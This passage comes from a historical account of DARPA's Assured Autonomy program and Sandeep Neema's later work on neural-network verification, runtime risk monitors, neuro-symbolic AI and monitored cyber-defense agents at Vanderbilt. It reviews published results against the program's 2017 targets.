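Neema also showed a map of the funded teams, which lists HRL both as a developer of verification methods and, alongside the Army center, under the ground vehicle platform. The 2017 rules were meant to separate those roles, so the people who set the MRZR's test problems may have been less independent of the people who solved them than Neema had planned.

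### Estimating risk during operation

Vanderbilt's project covered both design and operation. In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai described its aims as verifying learned components where possible, monitoring them, and formalizing the safety case so that a computer could evaluate it as conditions changed. The project's ReSonAte tool addressed changing risk by calculating a hazard rate from threats and barriers.

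Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, tested it on a simulated car that had to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier against a collision was a neural network that steered by camera, and the second was automatic braking based on radar. To find out how often the first barrier worked, they ran 300 simulated scenes with a slow or stopped vehicle ahead. If n scenes had a particular condition, such as a blurred camera, and the car approached too fast in k of them, they estimated the barrier's chance of success as

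P = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With one failure in eight scenes, for example, the estimate is 80%, below the observed 87.5%. The added 1 and 2 keep the formula from giving 0% or 100% after only a few scenes. Hartsell and colleagues then combined the estimates for different conditions, assuming the conditions were independent.

The researchers compared ReSonAte's estimates with the actual number of collisions in 608 runs, which varied the weather and introduced faults such as blurred or partly blocked cameras. Collisions averaged 0.829 per minute. The full set of results was about 26 trillion times more probable under ReSonAte's changing estimates than under this fixed average, a log-likelihood difference of 30.9. The ratio is so large because it multiplies small advantages over hundreds of runs, averaging about 5% per run.

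ReSonAte could therefore tell riskier conditions from safer ones, although it overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily. The more serious limitation is that this car crashed almost every minute. A vehicle fit for public roads would crash so rarely that 300 random scenes might contain no failures to learn from. Hartsell and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that future work deliberately sample rare conditions.

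They also tried ReSonAte on a simulated undersea vehicle following a pipeline. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. It fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. They had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of runs.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

The first 2017 target concerned the size of the systems engineers could verify. Tools for verifying individual neural networks have since improved greatly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the winning tool in the main track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either by proving the property or finding an input that violated it. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

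The number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training, is no longer a reliable guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though these properties cover only limited changes to particular images. The competition's vision transformers, which use the type of design behind most large language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. However, the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this test is poor at exposing false proofs. The organizers also penalized ten of ACT's answers to other problems.

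Nine tools solved all 60 problems in a benchmark on aircraft taxiing. The benchmark's network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error, and two values that represent variation in the surroundings. One part of the network generates an image from these numbers, and another part steers by that image. A proof therefore covers every image the first part can generate, without anyone having to specify each one, but it does not cover real shadows or runway intersections that the first part cannot reproduce. The property being proved requires only that the steering stay close to a simple linear formula. Showing that the aircraft stays near the centerline takes further steps.

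Memory is another constraint. Many tools calculate limits on what each layer of a network can produce, and the simplest method tracks the range of each number separately. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Then x + y and x − y each lie between −2 and 2, and adding those ranges gives −4 to 4. But their sum is 2x, which can only lie between −2 and 2. More precise methods track such relationships but use much more memory on the graphics processor.

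Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided this work between two processors in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Splitting only the storage of the network's weights cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the limits unchanged. Splitting the calculation too halved the memory but required separate ranges in parts of the network. The limits remained valid, but in one deeper network they were looser by 750 or more, probably too loose to prove anything useful.

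### Results against the 2017 targets

These advances do not show whether the program met its first target. Neema's final-phase figure for that target was a whole system with 100 state variables and four to six learned components, but the competition mostly tests one network at a time.

Whether monitoring overhead meets the target depends on how it is measured. The risk calculation in ReSonAte's car took only 0.3 milliseconds, but it relied on much more demanding monitors. Adding them barely changed how busy the graphics processor was, which would satisfy even the final target of 10%. But the processor's memory use rose from 47.2% to 86.5%, and the time for each cycle rose from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, about nine times as long. At 50 kilometers per hour, the car travels 2.7 meters in the added time.

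There are no published results to compare with the other two targets, which cover the number of items of conditional evidence and the reduction in physical trials. The Berkeley team's thousands of simulated runs show how engineers might replace some physical trials, but not how many a finished aircraft would still need.

No public final report appears to compare the program's results with the targets. The closest document is *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, whose abstract lists an assurance architecture, a toolbox, workshops, publications and a neural-network verification competition. Neema had called the targets illustrative and asked bidders to propose their own, so the teams may have met agreed measures that DARPA never published. The tools are easier to trace because the program set up a public website for them, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The program intended the tools for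 both commercial and military engineers.

Neema handed over the program before leaving DARPA. The Pentagon's office of Operational Test and Evaluation listed William Martin as project lead on May 9, 2022, four months before Neema left.

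## Later DARPA programs and the return to Vanderbilt, 2019 to 2026

Neema started two more programs before leaving DARPA. With Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems (2019), he returned to the design tools he had worked on at Vanderbilt. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR (2022), addressed problems that Assured Autonomy had not solved. Both programs combined machine learning with explicit models and rules, as does Neema's later research at Vanderbilt.

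### Symbiotic Design

Neema presented Symbiotic Design to prospective bidders on August 12, 2019. In his slides, which appear in DARPA's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems Meeting* (2019), an engineer named Alice has to build a small unmanned aircraft. She divides the problem among specialist teams, combines their designs and builds a prototype. She discovers only then that the aircraft is too heavy to fly with its payload, or that her company cannot make the carbon-composite parts. Neema called this "construct by correction". The program returned to META's goal of correct-by-construction design and was meant to cut development from years to months.

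The META tools had automated part of this work, but according to Neema's comparison, engineers using them still built component models and design spaces by hand and explored hundreds of designs. Symbiotic Design was meant to automate those steps and explore millions of designs.

Neema used an unmanned undersea vehicle to show why testing even millions of designs blindly would not be enough. A vehicle with 5 subsystems, 10 components in each and 4 options per component has (4^10)^5 = 4^50 possible designs, or about 10^30, so a million tests would cover only one in 10^24. The plan was therefore for the computer to simulate some designs and learn a function that predicts speed and range from the hull form, navigation sensors, control algorithm, mission payload and battery. It would use this function to look for better designs, while people supplied rules and examples and guided the search.

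In 2001, Neema had already reported pruning design spaces of about this size. The older method removed designs that broke a stated rule but could not predict how well the rest would perform. A learned function can make that prediction, but it may be wrong about designs unlike those it was trained on. Assured Autonomy was trying to manage the same weakness in vehicles, though it matters less in design work, where engineers can test a promising candidate before anyone depends on it.

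### What Assured Autonomy had not solved

DARPA published the call for ANSR proposals on June 1, 2022, three months before Neema left. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with three results: tools for verifying systems with learned parts, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It gave no measurements and was arguing for a new program, so the two limits it then described are more informative than the praise.

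The first limit was that engineers who found a defect in a neural network could do little except retrain it, which "is not guaranteed to eliminate defects". In the Berkeley team's taxiing experiments, for example, retraining helped overall, but the network's success rate fell when the team added more images of the intersection where it was failing.

The second limit was that the safe behavior a monitor triggers, such as stopping whenever camera images look strange, may prevent collisions but also keep an aircraft from finishing its job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor interrupts a surveillance drone at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance of completing a two-hour mission without an interruption is e^(−6), or about 1 in 400. If the network really is unreliable when the images look strange, the network has to improve, because a better monitor cannot solve the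 problem.

### Combining neural and symbolic learning

DARPA proposed neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. Engineers can analyze rules and equations and reuse them in other systems, but rules work poorly for camera images and for situations that nobody anticipated. DARPA's example was Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks. Neural networks handle images well, but they fit patterns in their training data without representing what caused those patterns.

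Many earlier systems used a network for perception and passed its output to a rule-based program. DARPA wanted the two to change each other during training. For example, a network might learn to track a truck in drone video. After each round of training, a second program looks for a short description that reproduces the truck's positions, such as "follows the road at 40 kilometers per hour". If the network has placed the truck on a rooftop in one frame, the description will not fit that position, and the next round uses the mismatch to adjust the network. Training continues until the description stops changing. In use, the system would again alternate between the network and the description until it found an answer consistent with both.

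This could help with both limits. Engineers could repair some defects by correcting a rule, and a network that made fewer strange errors would trigger fewer interruptions. Engineers could also check the description against a safety requirement, which they cannot do with millions of network weights. But any resulting proof would still depend on the system correctly linking pixels to the word "truck". Wrong rules would also add errors, such as rejecting a real truck on the roof of a parking garage because trucks don't belong on rooftops.

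DARPA called its sketch "notional" and invited other designs. It cited two results from other researchers as grounds for confidence. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson et al., 2020) presented control policies learned as small programs that people could read and verify, and the policies avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. *3DP3* (Gothoskar et al., 2021) used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were in a scene, which in several cases raised accuracy 30% to 40% above the baseline. Both tasks were narrower than the one DARPA had in mind.

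That task was a surveillance mission over a crowded city. A person would choose the area, and the aircraft would then work by itself, deciding where to fly, distinguishing hostile people from bystanders and building a picture of the situation. It would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a person would supervise its use. The first phase split the problem into parts and made each easier. For example, teams could test decisions about where to fly while assuming the aircraft recognized everything perfectly. Later phases would join the parts and end with live exercises.

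DARPA also asked teams to identify the "assured region," the part of a system's behavior where the assurance held for a given requirement, and to estimate the risk outside it. For example, a drone that must stay 10 meters from every building may have a provably safe route through only some streets. Relaxing the requirement to 5 meters would add streets but leave less room for error. A separate team would attack the finished systems and their safety arguments, a role that none of the four groups in the 2017 plan had.

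DARPA wanted performance to fall by less than 5% when a scene changed, for example when it included different kinds of vehicles or different movements. It also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems, which it expected to recognize objects with about 60% accuracy. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60%, so for that measure the target makes sense only if it refers to errors, which would have to fall from about 40% to 4%.

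Alvaro Velasquez ran ANSR after Neema. ANSR partly funded Bloomfield and Rushby's method for judging confidence in assurance cases, which improves how people review an argument but does not test whether hybrid systems learn more reliably. The program's final phase was originally scheduled to end in about January 2027. The neuro-symbolic approach has also drawn support outside DARPA, though that support is not evidence that it works. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, published in March 2026, called for $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic research on safety-critical systems.

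### The claim about large models

DARPA also argued that the industry's trend toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters was "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data they needed. It added that such models did not suit defense, where computing power is often scarce and systems must be auditable and work in unfamiliar environments.

The general forecast was wrong. Companies kept training larger models after 2022, and the models became far more capable. They have also become useful for assurance work, such as building the verification tool Vibecheck. A committee that Neema briefed found, in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), that large language models could translate plain-language requirements into formal specifications. Writing these specifications by hand had always been one of the main burdens of symbolic methods,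 so large models may turn out to be part of the neuro-symbolic approach rather than a rival to it.

The narrower points about defense have held up better. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for the computer on a small drone, and the drone may have no connection to a data center. Engineers can still use a large model on the ground to prepare data, write code or train a smaller model.

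Auditability remains a serious problem. The National Academies committee wrote that the size of these models and their training data had made it "virtually impossible" to trace an error to its cause, which safety engineers normally have to do. Formal verification has not solved this problem. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition were less than a millionth of the size of the models DARPA was writing about.

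The point about unfamiliar places is harder to judge. The committee thought a large model's broad knowledge could help where conditions vary, but warned that such models invent false results and that their performance fell short of safety standards. Its evidence stops at the end of 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. Even so, engineers cannot tell from better average performance how often a model will fail in an unfamiliar city.

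### Return to Vanderbilt

Neema became a professor of computer science at Vanderbilt in August 2020, two years before leaving DARPA. In September 2022, he became chair of a new council that oversees the Institute for Software Integrated Systems, according to Vanderbilt University's *Executive Council established to lead engineering institute*. He was the institute's director by September 2023, according to Vanderbilt's *Institute for Software Integrated Systems celebrates 25 years of growth*. The institute's founder, János Sztipanovits, recalled in Venture Nashville's *János Sztipanovits* that DARPA had invited Neema to run programs that "complement model-based technologies with AI-driven approaches".

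Neema continued to speak about Assured Autonomy after leaving the agency. DARPA listed a ten-minute talk by Neema with that title on October 4, 2022, at DARPA Forward, a series of events at universities. On March 24, 2023, Neema gave a 40-minute briefing on the program to a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. This was probably the Committee on Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications. The agenda (National Academies, 2023) does not name the committee, but Neema and another speaker that day, Reva Schwartz of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both appear among the people who briefed that one.

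The committee concluded that machine learning components fell short of safety standards, partly because their statistical methods discount rare events. It compared the best image classifier on a standard test, which was right 97% of the time, with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times the required rate. The comparison is rough because the test counts errors per image while safety standards often count failures per hour, but no plausible conversion would bring the classifier within the requirement. The committee therefore recommended designing the whole system to tolerate errors in its learned parts, for example by adding radar that works when a camera fails.

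Several of its other conclusions resemble Neema's. The committee wrote that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, and that some of the assumptions behind it cannot be checked before deployment. It called for an "outer loop" that detects new situations during operation, collects data on them and retrains the system. This is close to continual assurance, but Neema's influence is hard to isolate because 15 people briefed the committee and others had similar ideas. The committee also relied on retraining more than ANSR did. It called for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, and for further research on verification, including approaches other than scaling existing tools.

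### Learning and monitoring in cyber-defense agents

Neema's research at Vanderbilt applies some of these ideas to software that defends computer networks. SoS-VO's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense* describes a project under Neema, with funding from the National Security Agency, to learn, assure and evaluate "evolving behavior trees". A behavior tree is a branching chart of checks and actions that a program works through at every time step. One branch might check whether the attacker has changed strategy and, if so, choose a new defense. In an evolving behavior tree, neural networks make some of these decisions, but people can still see from the chart which decision the program is making and when.

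Vanderbilt researchers showed how a computer could learn the chart itself in Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*. Neema was not an author. They used genetic programming, which starts with a set of candidate trees, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over many generations. To save time, they scored the trees in a simple game in which a fire spreads through a network of ten points. The score was

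F = a × (points the defender can see) − b × (size of the tree) − c × (burning points, added up over time)

where a, b and c set the importance of each part. The best learned tree scored −19.45, the same as one that an expert had built by hand.

Potteiger and colleagues then added the neural networks and moved the tree to a more realistic simulation of 13 machines. When the attacker changed strategy partway through, the tree's average penalty was 19.56 points, 39% lower than the 32.03 of an earlier competition-winning agent. A version that received every change from the simulator had a penalty of 17.84, so the tree achieved most of the possible gain. However, the earlier agent identified the attacker's strategy only once, at the start, and the researchers did not test it with their change detector added. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of detecting changes than for the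 value of the tree. Against attackers that kept to one strategy, the tree did slightly worse than the earlier agent, though it added a readable record of the agent's decisions.

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) then built an assurance monitor for the same kind of agent, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. Koutsoukos had also co-written the monitor that detected heavy rain in the braking experiments. The earlier monitor measured how unusual an image was, but a computer network has a limited number of separate states, so the new one could use something close to a table. Over about a million steps of training against each attacker strategy, the researchers recorded which state followed each combination of state and defensive action. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the latest change was too rare in those records. The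 agent then restores the affected machine to a known safe state.

The choice of alarm threshold illustrates ANSR's second limit. With the threshold at zero, the monitor flagged only changes that had never occurred in training, and it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 runs against one attacker strategy and 1 of 1,000 against the other. When the researchers raised the threshold to a probability of 1 in 100,000, the monitor raised alarms in all 1,000 runs against the first strategy and 782 against the second. They kept the threshold at zero, so a change that occurred once in a million steps counts as familiar, although the agent has had almost no practice with it. A stricter monitor would have interrupted most runs, and the simulation's scoring penalizes restoring a machine as much as letting the attacker hold an important server for one step.

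The safe action also helped with recovery. When the attacker switched from one known strategy to the other, the monitor detected the switch at the next step. If the agent then restored the machine before changing its own strategy, there were at most two unfamiliar changes per run; otherwise, it kept moving into states it had never encountered. Against a strategy for which the agent had no trained response, the monitor still raised the alarm, but the unfamiliar changes continued. Samaddar and colleagues intended human experts to handle such cases.

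The table may not work for larger networks. The simulation represents its 13 machines with 52 bits, which allows 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion, combinations, and the method is practical only because few of them occur. Samaddar and colleagues also cautioned that a real network might behave differently from the simulator.

*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) was the next extension. The defender can see only some effects of the attacker's actions, so the team trained the agent to infer the attacker's last action. One neural network takes the states before and after a step, along with the defender's own action, and summarizes whatever else must have happened as a list of numbers. A second network predicts the later state from the earlier one, the defender's action and that summary. Training the two together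 teaches the first network to put the attacker's contribution into the summary. A third network learns to imitate the first, and a fourth translates its summaries into named actions.

Samaddar and colleagues reported high accuracy in simulation, including when the attacker changed strategy. However, the translation step needs examples labeled with the attacker's true actions. The team had to modify the simulator to get these labels, and defenders of a real network would rarely have them. The method also learns a separate model of the attacker for each of the agent's defense strategies, so a new defense strategy requires new training. Like the braking proof, these predictions are conditional evidence and need a monitor.

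### The hackathon and the institute's new name

In October 2025 Vanderbilt and Amazon Web Services held the Mission Autonomy Hackathon, a five-day student competition in Nashville. SoS-VO's *Mission Autonomy Hackathon at Vanderbilt (Oct 6–10, 2025)* lists Neema and Michael Almeida of Amazon as the planning team. Teams of six or seven students worked on problems such as coordinating disaster response and protecting maritime infrastructure, from planning a mission to analyzing it afterward. The announced judging criteria emphasized technical innovation, integration strategy and critical analysis, with no separate mention of safety assurance. More than 100 students took part. Two University of Florida teams won $35,000 of the $70,000 in prizes, according to the university's *UF Engineering teams take top honors at Mission Autonomy Hackathon* (2025). Vanderbilt later gave Neema a corporate collaboration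 award for this work.

The institute announced in September 2026 that it had become the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. It said "convergent" refers to the range of fields its projects now bring together, as on a highway where human drivers share the road with AI-driven vehicles and city planners use the traffic data. ICONS describes its methods as "model-based, deductive, and symbolic approaches", which it increasingly combines with neural and generative AI. Its current projects include a tool framework called Continuous Assurance-Integrated Development. According to ICONS, the framework tracks dependencies between models and other engineering files and manages changes to them. Engineers need a record of these dependencies to work out which parts of a safety argument to recheck after an update.
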